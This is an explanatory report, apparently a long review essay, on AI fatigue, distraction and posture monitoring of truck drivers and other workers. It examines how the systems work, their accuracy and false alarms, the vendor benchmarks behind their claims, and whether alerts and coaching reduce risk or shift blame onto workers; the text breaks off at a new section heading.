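# AI monitoring of workers in dangerous jobs: does it prevent injuries or move the blame?

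## What is being monitored, and what happens to the readings?

Employers in trucking, delivery, warehousing, construction and mining use cameras and body-worn sensors to detect signs that a worker is tired, distracted, overheating or moving in a way that may cause injury. Software interprets the readings, often on the device itself, and warns the worker, a supervisor or both. The companies that sell these systems present them as a way to prevent accidents. Critics object that the systems draw attention to the worker's behaviour and away from how the employer organises the work.

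Suppose a truck driver on a highway closes their eyes for two seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, the truck travels about 55 metres in that time. The cab has a driver monitoring system, which uses a driver-facing camera and software to detect signs of drowsiness or distraction and raise an alert. One such system is Guardian, from the Australian company Seeing Machines. The company's material for managers and drivers shows what happens next.

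### One eye closure, step by step

Infrared lights illuminate the driver's face so that the camera works in a dark cab. The software tracks the driver's eyelids, gaze and head position. Seeing Machines' *Get home safely with Guardian* tells drivers that a fatigue event means their eyes are shut or almost shut for at least 1.5 seconds while the truck is moving at or above a set speed. The current model also estimates drowsiness continuously. According to the company's sales brochure, *Guardian Generation 3*, it rates the driver on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point scale from sleep research, and gives a first warning before the driver starts to nod off.

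An alarm sounds and the seat vibrates. Seeing Machines' *Managers Guide* (2020) for the previous model explains that in off-road settings such as mining, the vibration is designed to wake the driver. Nobody has looked at any footage yet, so a false alarm, when the driver is not drowsy, sounds and feels the same as a true one.

The unit then sends data and a video clip to the vendor's monitoring centre, where analysts in Australia and the United States work around the clock. An analyst watches the clip and classifies it. If the analyst confirms fatigue, the centre contacts a manager at the trucking company within minutes, under a plan the two companies agreed beforehand. At three in the morning that manager is probably a dispatcher. The dispatcher can call the driver and tell them to take a break or end the shift, two of the responses Seeing Machines' *Guardian driver fatigue and distraction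 solution* mentions. The centre does not normally call anyone about distraction, such as a driver looking at a phone. Those events stay in a web portal until a manager opens them.

Coaching may come days later. A supervisor goes through the recorded event with the driver and talks about what to do differently.

For each event, the stored record holds the duration, the truck's speed, the distance it covered, the alarms that went off, the GPS position and the video of the driver. Managers can open it for up to 12 months. The unit also keeps about 24 hours of footage in a loop, including driver-facing video, and overwrites it as the truck drives. Seeing Machines, however, tells drivers that Guardian records data only when it detects an event. "Records" may mean "sends to the company" there, but a driver who relied on that assurance would not expect a full day of footage to exist. The loop matters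 most after a crash, because somebody has to pull the data or disconnect the unit before new footage replaces the old, and the truck usually belongs to the employer.

The record doesn't show when the driver last slept, who set the delivery time or how many nights in a row the driver was rostered to work. Some of that information exists elsewhere. An electronic logging device connected to the engine records driving hours automatically, but someone has to retrieve those hours and put them alongside the clip, which arrives automatically.

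A driver who objects to the filming can cover the sensor, but the system logs this as a "field of view" event, and a manager can ask for an immediate email whenever one occurs.

### Software that acts without a manager

The Guardian sequence relies on the judgement of two people, the analyst who checks the clip and the manager who decides what to do about it. During 2026 several vendors released software that takes over part of each job. Their announcements are reasonable evidence of what the products do, but not of whether they make anyone safer.

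Checking a clip is easier to automate than deciding what to do about it, but software can now do some of both. Motive, a US company that sells cameras and software to fleets, checks every event with a combination of AI and "targeted human review", in which people look at only selected clips. The Trucker, a trade newspaper, reported in May 2026 that managers can also set Motive's software to contact a driver when it detects fatigue. In CCJ's *Motive introduces new integrated hardware and AI innovations*, Motive's chief executive describes the aim as the right action at the right moment, "whether or not anyone is watching".

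Samsara, a competitor, launched a talking version in February. *Samsara unveils AI-powered truck driver coach during Super Bowl* (Overdrive, 2026) describes a synthetic voice that speaks to a drowsy or speeding driver through the dashcam and checks that the driver responds. The product also delivers weekly performance reviews through an animated avatar, which a company can model on one of its managers. A month later Samsara (2026) added software that automatically sorts safety events, sending high-risk drivers to a human coach and everyone else to self-guided coaching. A safety manager at Ecolab, a Samsara customer, reported sending drivers more than 5,000 coaching events in 30 days.

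Netradyne's *Next-Generation Platform for Fleet Safety and Operations* (2026) announces two software agents. One picks out drivers for coaching, using goals that managers define. The other compiles a collision record containing video, the first notice to the insurer, a reconstruction of the crash and the driver's history, and can send it to the safety department, dispatch, claims staff, lawyers or an insurance adjuster. The published list of the record's contents does not include the dispatcher's history.

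Managers still write the rules in all of these products, but they no longer have occasion to look at a particular driver on a particular night and wonder why that driver is so tired. The record also changes. If a driver keeps going after an automated voice instruction to pull over, the log contains a warning and a refusal, and it is harder to establish what the company knew if no manager saw the event.

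### The kinds of device

Driver monitoring systems are in use off the highway too. The heavy-machinery maker Caterpillar offers one that measures how long an operator's eyes stay closed and how the head is positioned. It alerts the operator with a seat vibration and an audio alarm, and a monitoring centre notifies staff on site. Developers keep trying to warn drivers earlier. Raczon (2026), in *AI-Powered Monitor Aims to Catch Driver Drowsiness Earlier*, reported in November on a sensor from the fleet-technology company Teletrac Navman that tracks eye movements too small for people to notice in themselves. In the same week, another supplier, Geotab, added fatigue monitoring, two-way audio and location-based privacy controls (Automotive Fleet, *Geotab Adds AI-Powered Driver Coaching and Fatigue Detection Features*, 2026).

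Event recorders work more simply. *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*, from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety, describes units that save an event when the vehicle passes a preset threshold for speeding, swerving, hard braking or rapid acceleration. Some models add cameras that save footage from just before and after the event. Without a camera, the recorder holds data only about the vehicle, so the driver's condition has to be guessed.

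Outside vehicles, monitoring systems commonly track posture. Motion sensors on the body, or a camera whose software estimates joint angles, produce a score for the strain of a lift or a reach. Traditionally, a trained observer did this occasionally, using a checklist. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of worker sensing in manufacturing, describes a decisive shift towards continuous automated scoring. In construction, Sriram, Mokaria and Singh (2026), in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification*, built a research system that takes video from body-worn and wall-mounted cameras, looks for missing helmets, vests and gloves, scores posture, and matches each violation to a federal safety standard. It analyses the video after the shift has ended, which keeps computing costs low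 but means it cannot warn anyone in time. It produces a report on each worker, with time-stamped frames as evidence.

Other wearable sensors measure the body's internal state. The survey by Pereira and colleagues covers a network that combined heart signals, skin temperature and motion to predict physical fatigue in 43 workers at a real manufacturing site. Heart rate and skin temperature can also indicate heat strain, since both tend to rise as the body tries to shed heat. Electroencephalography (EEG) headbands measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Pereira and colleagues think such equipment is hard to use in industry because it is specialised and intrusive, and movement corrupts the signal.

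How much of this data is biometric depends on the definition. In the broad sense, biometric data is any data measured from a person's body, including heartbeat, skin temperature, brain activity, eyelid closure and posture. A hard-braking recorder falls outside this definition because it records only the vehicle's behaviour. Some laws use a stricter definition, under which the data must be able to identify the person. A pulse reading or a posture score does not ordinarily do that by itself, although the employer generally knows who is wearing the device. Cameras are harder to classify. Seeing Machines assures drivers that Guardian uses facial features only to determine drowsiness and does not identify them. A camera that matched a driver's face to a stored template at the start of a shift would be biometric in the strict sense. The construction prototype is somewhere between the two, because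 it recognises the same worker from one clip to the next by appearance.

### Deaths, and what researchers count instead

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) counted 5,070 deaths from work injuries in the United States in 2024, the latest year with published figures. Transportation incidents caused 1,937 of them, or 38 percent, and 1,146 of those were roadway incidents involving motor vehicles. Of the 5,070 people killed, 798 were drivers of heavy trucks. The census covers only people at work, so it excludes others killed in the same incidents, such as a family in a car hit by a truck.

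Construction Dive, a trade news site, gives the bureau's figures by industry:

| Industry, 2024 | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 1,034 | 9.2 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 865 | 12.2 |
| Mining, quarrying, oil and gas extraction | 92 | 13.8 |
| All industries | 5,070 | 3.3 |

Causes of death differ considerably between trades. In construction, falls, slips and trips killed 389 people and transportation incidents killed 244, so driver-facing cameras could help prevent at most a quarter of the industry's deaths. Exposure to extreme heat or cold killed 53 people across all industries. Posture sensors address back and shoulder strains, which can end a working life but hardly ever kill, so death counts are no use for judging them.

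Deaths are also too rare for a single employer to learn much from. At the rate in the table, a transport company with 1,000 full-time workers would expect roughly one death every eight years, so it could not tell from its own deaths whether recently installed cameras were helping. Injuries are more frequent, but a fleet may still need years to record enough of them to tell. Researchers and companies therefore tend to measure a proxy for injuries, such as fatigue events or harsh braking. One Australian truck study, for instance, counted fatigue events and had no crash data.

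Proxies are attractive because they accumulate quickly, but a drop in them may not mean fewer injuries. Fewer fatigue events will mean fewer crashes if the software is detecting real fatigue, if drivers have not simply become tired in ways the camera misses, and if long eye closures are a major cause of crashes. Harsh braking is an even less certain proxy. NIOSH points out that one hard stop may be the safest thing the driver could have done, while repeated hard stops may indicate fatigue or distraction. Around 2021, NIOSH still listed as a research question whether drivers who brake hard more often have more crashes.

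Most of the evidence comes from trucking, partly because so many people die on the road and partly because it is easy to take measurements in a truck. The driver sits in one seat facing one camera, the vehicle supplies power, and rates can be calculated per hour or kilometre driven. Building sites lack these advantages. Sriram and colleagues note that hi-vis vests and helmets make workers look alike to tracking software, and that detection gets worse when people cluster together or the light changes. Pereira and colleagues found that researchers had mostly validated factory posture-monitoring systems under controlled conditions.

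### Where monitoring ranks among safety measures

Safety professionals rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* sets out five levels, from most to least preferred:

1. Elimination, which removes the hazard.
2. Substitution, which replaces it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls, which keep the hazard from reaching the worker.
4. Administrative controls, which change how people work.
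5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and helmets.

Elimination, substitution and engineering controls rank highest in the hierarchy of controls because they work without much human action. Administrative controls and protective equipment need continual effort from workers and their supervisors.

For the driver at three in the morning, elimination would mean not sending the load overnight. An engineering control would be a truck that brakes by itself when the driver fails to. NIOSH lists adequate rest breaks as an administrative control, which ranks lower than one might expect.

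In-cab alerts are harder to classify, but they belong with coaching and rest breaks among the administrative controls. A vendor could reasonably call an alert an engineering control because it is a piece of equipment. According to NIOSH, though, the best engineering controls block the hazard before it reaches the worker, need little action from the user and prevent the user from interfering with them. A fatigue-event alert sounds after the driver's eyes have closed, does nothing unless the driver responds, and fails if someone covers the lens. Warnings based on rising drowsiness can come earlier, but they still depend on the driver's response and an uncovered lens. The important difference between these administrative controls is who has to act, since only the employer can change a roster, while an alert leaves the driver to deal with the tiredness.

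Employers could use the readings to change how work is organized. If fatigue events cluster on one route or in the last two hours of a night shift, the company can change the route or the shift. Pereira and colleagues cite a similar case from manufacturing, in which researchers used recorded video to find the most straining tasks and gave them to robots, cutting ergonomic stress by 13 percent. They found such uses to be rare, and identified no validated system in the published research that connects live readings of a worker's state to scheduling decisions and lets the worker respond. Their search left out companies' proprietary systems and concentrated on industrial work, so it does not show what trucking firms do with their data. A dispatcher who ends a driver's shift after a call from the monitoring centre also changes the schedule, though only for that night.

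### Two claims

The first claim about monitoring is that it prevents injuries because the alert wakes the driver, the call gets them off the road, and the coaching changes what they do next month. This claim should be tested against crashes and injuries, with proxy measures as weaker evidence.

The second claim is that monitoring moves responsibility from the employer's schedules and equipment to the worker's conduct. The evidence for this is what companies, insurers and courts do with the readings, including whether repeated fatigue events lead to a new roster or a disciplinary meeting. The readings could also be used against the employer. A log showing that the monitoring centre phoned a manager four times in a week, and that the manager did nothing, could support a claim of negligent supervision, meaning that the employer knew or should have known of a worker's dangerous conduct and failed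 to act.

Monitoring can prevent an injury and shift blame in the same two seconds. When a driver falls asleep at the wheel, a vibrating seat may save their life, but the clip of them asleep stays on file. If the same driver crashes a month later, lawyers will find that clip long before they find the roster that might explain the driver's tiredness. A company or a driver might accept that trade, but monitoring could still shift blame if crashes fell, and it could still prevent injuries if many drivers were unfairly dismissed.

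## How accurately do the systems detect fatigue, distraction and strain?

Camera systems detect fatigue indirectly, using software to infer from a driver's eyelids whether the driver is drowsy. Heat and posture sensors are just as indirect, since a watch measures pulse and a clip-on sensor measures the angle of the back. When the software wrongly infers drowsiness, the driver gets a needless alert and is recorded as tired.

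### How eyelids become a fatigue event

The usual research measure is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure. *Fatigue Driving Detection Method Based on Combination of BP Neural Network* traces it to a driving-simulator study by Wierwille and colleagues, who defined it as the share of a minute in which the eyes are at least 80 percent closed. It reflects slow droops of the eyelid rather than blinks. For a camera, the calculation is a matter of counting:

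PERCLOS = (frames with eyes closed ÷ all frames in the period) × 100

A camera that takes 60 frames a second records 3,600 in a minute. If the eyes are closed in 360 of them, PERCLOS is 10 percent.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a closed eye. *Evaluation of a Fatigue Detector Using Eye Closure-Associated Indicators*, a simulator study of truck drivers, notes that some researchers require the eyelid to cover 70 percent of the pupil, others 75 or 80, and a few all of it. Full coverage is a poor test because a drowsy person's eyelid tends to droop over only part of the pupil. The study used 75 percent, give or take five, over 30-second periods, and ignored closures of 200 milliseconds or less. Two products can therefore report different PERCLOS figures for the same face.

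Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, calls PERCLOS one of the most validated indices for detecting drowsiness passively. In experiments, it rises after sleep deprivation, after shortened sleep and at night. In some studies, though, it did not rise when people were only moderately drowsy, and it has also failed in older adults and in aviation tasks. Abe concludes that no single index is yet the best marker of drowsiness in real driving.

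The 1.5-second threshold for a fatigue event requires one long closure, while PERCLOS adds up closure over time. A single closure of 1.5 seconds adds only 2.5 percentage points to a one-minute PERCLOS. A driver whose eyes close for half a second, twelve times in a minute, reaches a PERCLOS of 10 percent without triggering a fatigue event.

Commercial systems use more than a ratio or a time measurement. The system in the Australian truck study ran classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort cases into categories. The vendor had trained them on a database of more than 500 drowsy drivers. They used the eyelid's opening and shape, the pupil and the head angle to avoid mistaking other movements for closed eyes. The analyst received a three-second clip, along with the truck's speed, acceleration and location.

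### Where the reading fails

Looking down is a common cause of false drowsiness alarms. When a driver reads a delivery note, a dashboard camera sees the eyelid cover the pupil much as it does when the driver is sleepy. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) describes a webcam prototype tested on ten people at a computer. It gave false alarms in 6 percent of instances, mostly when people looked down or partly covered their face with a hand. It missed drowsiness in about 3 percent, often because the head was at an extreme angle or the light kept changing. These percentages are a poor guide to error rates in trucks, but the same causes apply there.

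In the Australian study, the vendor deliberately set the alarm to sound when a driver's head dropped towards their lap, because the driver might be asleep or distracted. An analyst reviewed the alarm afterwards. The vendor's choice is defensible, but it means a driver looking for a dropped pen could hear a voice alert for fatigue.

Some sunglasses cause a different failure. The infrared light these cameras use reduces the effect of strong sun on the face and passes through most sunglasses, but some lenses block it and some frames obstruct the view of the eyelid. The software then discards the images it cannot read and gives no warning, so the driver cannot tell whether the system judged them alert or could not see their eyes.

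Eye shape matters most in simple detectors. Many of them use the eye aspect ratio, roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width, and treat the eye as closed below a cut-off. A person with naturally narrow eye openings is closer to that cut-off when wide awake, so a fixed value would probably give them more false alarms. Adjusting to the individual should help. *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (Brown, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a reissue of 2022 research for the US road-safety agency, found that doing so improved a drowsiness detector, although that detector relied mainly on the vehicle's movements.

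A correct detection can also come too late, because an eye closure must last 1.5 seconds before it counts as a fatigue event. Warnings built into new vehicles are meant to come somewhat earlier. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires a warning at level 8 of the nine-point Karolinska scale, which means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake, and allows one at level 7. Brown and colleagues describe an algorithm that, in a simulator, predicted drowsiness six seconds before a drowsy driver drifted out of the lane. Six seconds is enough time to correct the steering but not to find somewhere to sleep. For that, a warning has to come while the driver is only moderately drowsy, when PERCLOS is least dependable.

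### A thousand hours of driving

The chance that a fatigue alert is right depends on how common fatigue is among the drivers being monitored, as well as on the detector's test score.

A hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of fatigue events and gives one false alarm every 10 hours. Realistic event rates come from the Australian truck study, which found 56 events per 1,000 hours driven when nobody received an alert, and 1.3 per 1,000 hours in a later period, when an alarm sounded in the cab and the monitoring centre also contacted the company.

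| In 1,000 hours of driving | 56 fatigue events | 1.3 fatigue events |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 50.4 | 1.2 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 34% | 1% |

Statisticians call the bottom row the positive predictive value. It equals *ce* ÷ (*ce* + *f*), where *c* is the share of events the detector catches, *e* is the number of events and *f* is the number of false alarms. When drivers become less tired, *e* falls, but the false alarms continue because people still look down and rub their eyes. In the right-hand column, a driver on ten-hour shifts hears a false alarm every shift and a true alert about once in 85 shifts.

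A more sensitive detector would barely help. Even if it caught all 1.3 events, only about 1 percent of alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could give no more than one false alarm in roughly 850 hours. Alerts therefore become less trustworthy as fatigue becomes rarer, so if a company reduces fatigue by improving its rosters, its drivers will have good reason to ignore the alarm.

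The real numbers would be messier. The study counts only events that the software flagged and an analyst confirmed, so both columns omit some fatigue, and false alarms vary with the route and the driver. Neither problem changes the conclusion much unless false alarms are very rare.

Human review makes the reports that reach the company more accurate. Suppose an analyst rejects 95 percent of the false alarms and confirms 95 percent of the true alerts. With 56 events, the manager gets about 48 true reports and 5 false ones, so nine in ten are right. With 1.3 events, the manager gets about one true report and five false ones. One in six is far better than the one in a hundred that would be right without review, but a dispatcher who ordered a driver off the road would still usually be acting on a false alarm. If the analyst rejected 99 percent of the false alarms, about half the reports in this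 second case would be true.

Human review happens after the seat has vibrated, so it cannot prevent a false alarm in the cab. Analysts also cannot catch events that the software never flagged. If a vendor sends only selected clips to reviewers, as Motive does, the software's errors in the rest go uncorrected.

### What vendors claim, and who paid for the tests

"Accuracy" in a sales announcement could mean several of these numbers. In Work Truck's *Lytx Fatigue Detection Technology Surges in Fleet Adoption, Achieves 90% Accuracy* (2025), an executive of the camera company Lytx says its combination of AI and human review is 90 percent accurate and that competitors are typically below 50 percent. If accuracy means the share of reports that were right, it depends heavily on how tired the drivers were, and a competitor with an equally good camera could score below 50 percent in a better-rested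 fleet. If it means the share of fatigue events caught, a system could score 90 percent even if 99 of every 100 alerts were wrong. The article describes no test that would show which meaning applies.

The best-known outside test did not cover fatigue at all. Camden, Soccolich and colleagues (2023), in *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, compared cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which revised the report in October 2025. Motive paid for it. One driver staged unsafe behaviour on a test track while an experimenter noted which cameras gave the correct alert. The results for two of the behaviours were:

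| Staged behaviour | Trials | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call, day | 15 | 100% | 53% | 73% |
| Phone call, twilight | 9 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Phone call, night | 15 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Texting in lap, day | 15 | 67% | 40% | 20% |
| Texting in lap, twilight | 9 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Texting in lap, night | 15 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Even the sponsor's camera missed nearly half of the texting done with the phone in the driver's lap, which is the sort of phone use a driver would try to hide. For some behaviours, results also depended on where the installer mounted the camera on the windshield, although every position followed the vendors' instructions.

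The scoring did not count a false alarm against a camera as long as the right alert also came, so a camera that issued every kind of alert all day would have scored 100 percent. Camden and colleagues noted false alarms but did not study them in depth. Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers because it produced too many false alarms, and customers can adjust alert thresholds because drivers complain about the number of alerts. The camera in a given truck may therefore perform differently from the one tested on the track.

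Motive advertised the study as showing that its camera alerted drivers 86 percent of the time, against 21 percent for Samsara's. According to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026), Samsara objected that the test units had safety features disabled, and in February 2026 an arbitrator awarded it $30.3 million, partly over Motive's use of this and another benchmark. Motive's product page, *AI Dashcam*, now carries a notice that the arbitrator found its claims of being three to four times better than Samsara "literally false". The decision is confidential, so outsiders cannot see which part of the comparison failed. Camden and colleagues do report learning after the study that Samsara's seat-belt alert had not been properly enabled. They also state that they did not assess whether any camera was better than another, although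 Motive's advertising used their work to claim that its camera was.

The same institute ran a similar test of a camera from Nauto. Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* (2025) reports that it scored perfectly on alerts for distraction and poor driving behaviour, and took an average of 3.8 seconds to alert the driver. This test also used staged behaviour, such as phone use, close following and rolling stops. Falling asleep at the wheel is much harder to stage safely than a phone call, which may be why these comparisons avoid it.

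Academic researchers also have a conflict of interest when they compare their own system with a rival product. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring*, built a warning system that considers the road and the vehicle as well as the driver. They compared it with a baseline derived from openpilot, a driver-assistance system for cars, using moments that people had labelled as deserving a warning or not. Their system had a 0.725 probability of ranking a moment that deserved a warning above one that did not, compared with 0.563 for the baseline and 0.5 for guessing. Fourteen drivers then tried both systems on the road and found the new system's warnings more appropriate and better timed than openpilot's, but also more annoying.

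Drivers' reports of false alerts are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. In *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US motor insurers fund. Among drivers who used the system, 97 percent had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37 percent a drowsiness alert. Owners thought some alerts were false, but the researchers concluded that misunderstandings about what should trigger an alert had distorted that impression.

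The industry has no agreed way to test the aftermarket systems that fleets usually add to trucks, according to companies interviewed for *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review done for the UK's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which paid for it. The companies said that cameras had improved greatly in two or three years, including with sunglasses, facial hair and masks, but they did not expect suitable standards for some years. Testing is difficult partly because the product includes the clip review and the reports to managers as well as the alert.

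Systems that come with the vehicle face more scrutiny. The *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) from Euro NCAP, a car-safety rating programme, includes an appendix on accessories that obstruct the camera's view. The European Commission leaves manufacturers to validate their own drowsiness warnings on at least ten people. The Commission explains in its regulation that the technology is relatively immature and that requirements should be "realistic and attainable".

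None of these tests shows what share of real fatigue events a truck camera on sale today catches or how many false alarms it gives per hour, and the thousand-hour calculation needs both numbers. A fleet could measure its own false alarm rate by running the cameras silently for a month and having someone review every clip.

### The heat model that scored 95 percent

Ullah and Khan (2026), in *Enhancing Construction Worker Safety in Extreme Heat*, report a model that sorts building workers into low, moderate and high heat-stress risk with 95.40 percent accuracy on test data. Nineteen men on a site in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, wore Garmin smartwatches between June and October 2023. The watches recorded heart rate, heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats), breathing rate, blood oxygen and a stress score.

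Ullah and Khan trained the model on 80 percent of the 418,518 one-minute windows of data and tested it on the rest. They describe no separation by worker, so the same men almost certainly appear in both sets, often with minutes from the same afternoon. The test therefore cannot show how well the model would work on a new worker. It would be fairer to train the model on fifteen of the men and test it on the other four.

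The labels are a bigger problem because Ullah and Khan derived them from the model's own inputs. They assigned each minute a risk level using thresholds on heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing, oxygen and stress score. Elsewhere they describe the watch's stress score, one of those inputs, as the ground truth. No doctor diagnosed heat stress and nobody measured core body temperature. The model mostly had to learn a rule that its makers had already written down and that a spreadsheet could apply without error. The thresholds also fit the workers badly, since high risk requires a heart rate above 185 and the highest recorded among them was 129.

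The published summary of the readings is stranger still. For all five signals, the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) are almost exactly what a random-number generator would produce if every whole number in the range were equally likely:

| Signal | Range | Reported mean and standard deviation | If every whole number were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, beats per minute | 60–129 | 94.45 and 20.19 | 94.5 and 20.21 |
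| Heart rate variability, milliseconds | 400–799 | 599.35 and 115.50 | 599.5 and 115.47 |
| Blood oxygen, percent | 88–100 | 94.00 and 3.74 | 94.0 and 3.74 |
| Breaths per minute | 10–19 | 14.50 and 2.87 | 14.5 and 2.87 |
| Stress score | 0–99 | 49.59 and 28.86 | 49.5 and 28.87 |

Human readings do not normally spread out like this. Blood oxygen in healthy people clusters near the top of its range, and a labourer's heart rate takes some values more often than others. The match may come from a mistake in preparing the table or from a processing step the paper does not mention. Either way, a model could score 95 percent on numbers like these without any heat being involved, because the labels follow from the inputs. Ullah and Khan offer the data on request, but the accuracy figure deserves no weight until someone has checked the data.

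### Measuring a bend is not measuring a risk

Posture sensors have the opposite weakness. They measure something real, the angle of the body, but that angle is only part of what injures people. *Wearable Technologies* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explains that the force and speed of a movement also matter. One heavy lift from a bent position may injure a worker who hardly ever bends. A hip sensor would record that lift as one bend and give a worse score to a colleague who bends forty times to pick up empty cartons.

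Some manufacturers set the alert at a forward bend of 60 degrees. US government guidance says that risk generally grows as the body moves away from a neutral position, but it does not single out 60 degrees as the point where risk jumps. The measured angle may also be wrong. GAO found that accuracy varies with the number of sensors and the software, that some commercial systems use only one sensor, and that materials in industrial buildings can distort the magnetic readings some sensors use to determine their orientation. It identified six studies of how well such sensors measure posture in real workplaces, and none linked the readings to injuries. Pereira and colleagues point out a similar gap in research on camera-based scoring, where researchers tend to check whether the software gets the joint angles right rather than whether the resulting risk score is reliable.

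### Errors do not fall evenly

A system that is accurate on average can still barely work for some workers. The clearest evidence comes from the factory study of 43 workers covered by Pereira and colleagues, in which fatigue models trained on one demographic group did significantly worse on others. The evidence for cameras is thinner. Abe found cases in which PERCLOS missed drowsiness in older adults, and the companies interviewed by Deans and colleagues still find it hard to make a system work for every driver. The Virginia Tech comparison cannot show differences between drivers because its one test driver was a white man with glasses, and the heat model's data included no women.

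Test rules can allow such gaps. The European Commission lets manufacturers judge a drowsiness warning either by its average performance across the test subjects or by the minimum it achieves for 95 percent of them. The Commission prefers the second, because it protects drivers for whom the system works badly, but does not require it. A system that caught every drowsy episode in nine subjects and none in a tenth would average 90 percent.

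False alarms can be just as unevenly spread. The illustrative fleet averages one false alarm per 10 hours. If a tenth of its drivers got one every 2 hours, the rest would get one about every 18 hours. The first group would hear five in a 10-hour shift, and where pay depends on a safety score, they could lose money because of the shape of their eyes. Careful reviewers would remove most of those events before a manager saw them, but the drivers would still hear the alarms.

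## Do alerts and coaching reduce fatigue and risky driving?

An alert that is often wrong can still help if drivers act on the correct warnings, but even a perfect alert does nothing for a driver who opens the window and keeps driving. Only studies of working fleets can show how drivers respond. Fleets usually introduce alerts and coaching together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Driving also changes for unrelated reasons. If a company buys cameras after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better with or without them, so a study needs a comparison group to measure the cameras' effect.

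### Warning lights against supervisors

The best-designed study, *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), ran from 2012 to 2014 and covered 315 vehicles at 20 sites belonging to two companies. One company delivered refrigerated goods to convenience stores, and the other sent technicians to oil and gas wells in pickup trucks. Each vehicle carried a road-facing camera, a driver-facing camera and a small light near the mirror. The light stayed green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after harsh braking, swerving or a similar manoeuvre.

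The researchers, most of them from NIOSH, divided the sites into three groups. After a period without individual feedback, the first group got the lights alone while the second got the lights plus coaching, and then the two groups swapped. The third group, the control, got neither, although its cameras kept recording. During the coaching periods, supervisors were supposed to meet privately each week with every driver who had a serious clip, watch the video together and discuss safer habits. At the end, the lights and coaching stopped but the cameras kept recording. Throughout the study, every site displayed a weekly graph of its drivers' combined safety record, so even the control group got some feedback.

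The vendor's reviewers scored each clip from 0 to 4, and the study counted those scored 3 or 4, for faults such as texting or several lesser faults at once. The vendor normally adjusts the camera's sensitivity from time to time because drivers can learn to brake gently enough not to trigger it while still holding a phone. To avoid bias from those adjustments, the researchers kept one very sensitive setting throughout and drew one clip per vehicle per day at random, which gave them 59,718 usable clips. Some of the improvement they measured could still come from drivers who braked more gently but kept using the phone.

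| Share of clips showing serious risky driving | Sites with lights and coaching | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Before lights or coaching | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Lights only | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Coaching plus lights | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| After both ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The control figure of 9.8 percent combines both feedback periods, and the lights-only figure comes from the sites that had not yet received coaching.

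Bell and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of risky clips divided by the number of clips without risky driving, and the ratio compares the fall in odds in one group with the fall in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For coaching plus lights, the ratio was 0.52 compared with the control sites (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82) and 0.61 compared with lights alone (0.43 to 0.86). For lights alone, it was 0.86 compared with the control sites (0.51 to 1.43). The data are therefore compatible with lights alone doing anything from roughly halving the odds to raising them by 43 percent, relative to the control sites.

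The raw counts suggest a smaller benefit from coaching than the published ratio of 0.52. The odds of a risky clip fell to 0.544 of their starting value at the coached sites and to 0.757 at the control sites, which makes a ratio of 0.72. The published figure comes from a regression model that handles each group and period separately and allows for repeated clips from the same vehicle, so the two numbers need not match. But the gap is large, and the paper does not discuss it. Going by the counts, the coached sites still had about a quarter fewer risky clips than if they had followed the control group's trend.

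The comparison put the lights at a disadvantage because they reacted only to harsh manoeuvres, while the reviewers also marked drivers down for texting and rolling through stop signs, which an accelerometer cannot detect. Bell and colleagues accept that lights might do better if the outcome were manoeuvres alone. The study also measured little fatigue, since yawning and drowsiness made up about 2 percent of the behaviours in the serious clips. Because the lights could not detect a driver's eyes closing, their poor result is weak evidence against a seat that vibrates when that happens.

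The improvement continued after the lights and coaching ended, at least until the end of the study. Seat belt use was a partial exception. During coaching, it rose among coached drivers and fell at the control sites (odds ratio 0.18), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after coaching stopped.

The study has several weaknesses. The 13 oil and gas sites were assigned to groups at random, but the seven delivery sites were not. The researchers dropped 16 percent of the clips because a camera was blocked or pointed the wrong way, and nobody knows how drivers behaved in those clips. The researchers also do not know what supervisors said in the sessions or whether any driver lost pay or a job. Nine in ten drivers had at least one serious clip in the coaching period. Supervisors logged at least one session with 88 percent of those drivers overall, but with only 52 percent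 at the worst site. The vendor would not score collisions, citing liability, so the study cannot show whether coaching prevented crashes.

### A drowsiness alarm from 2002

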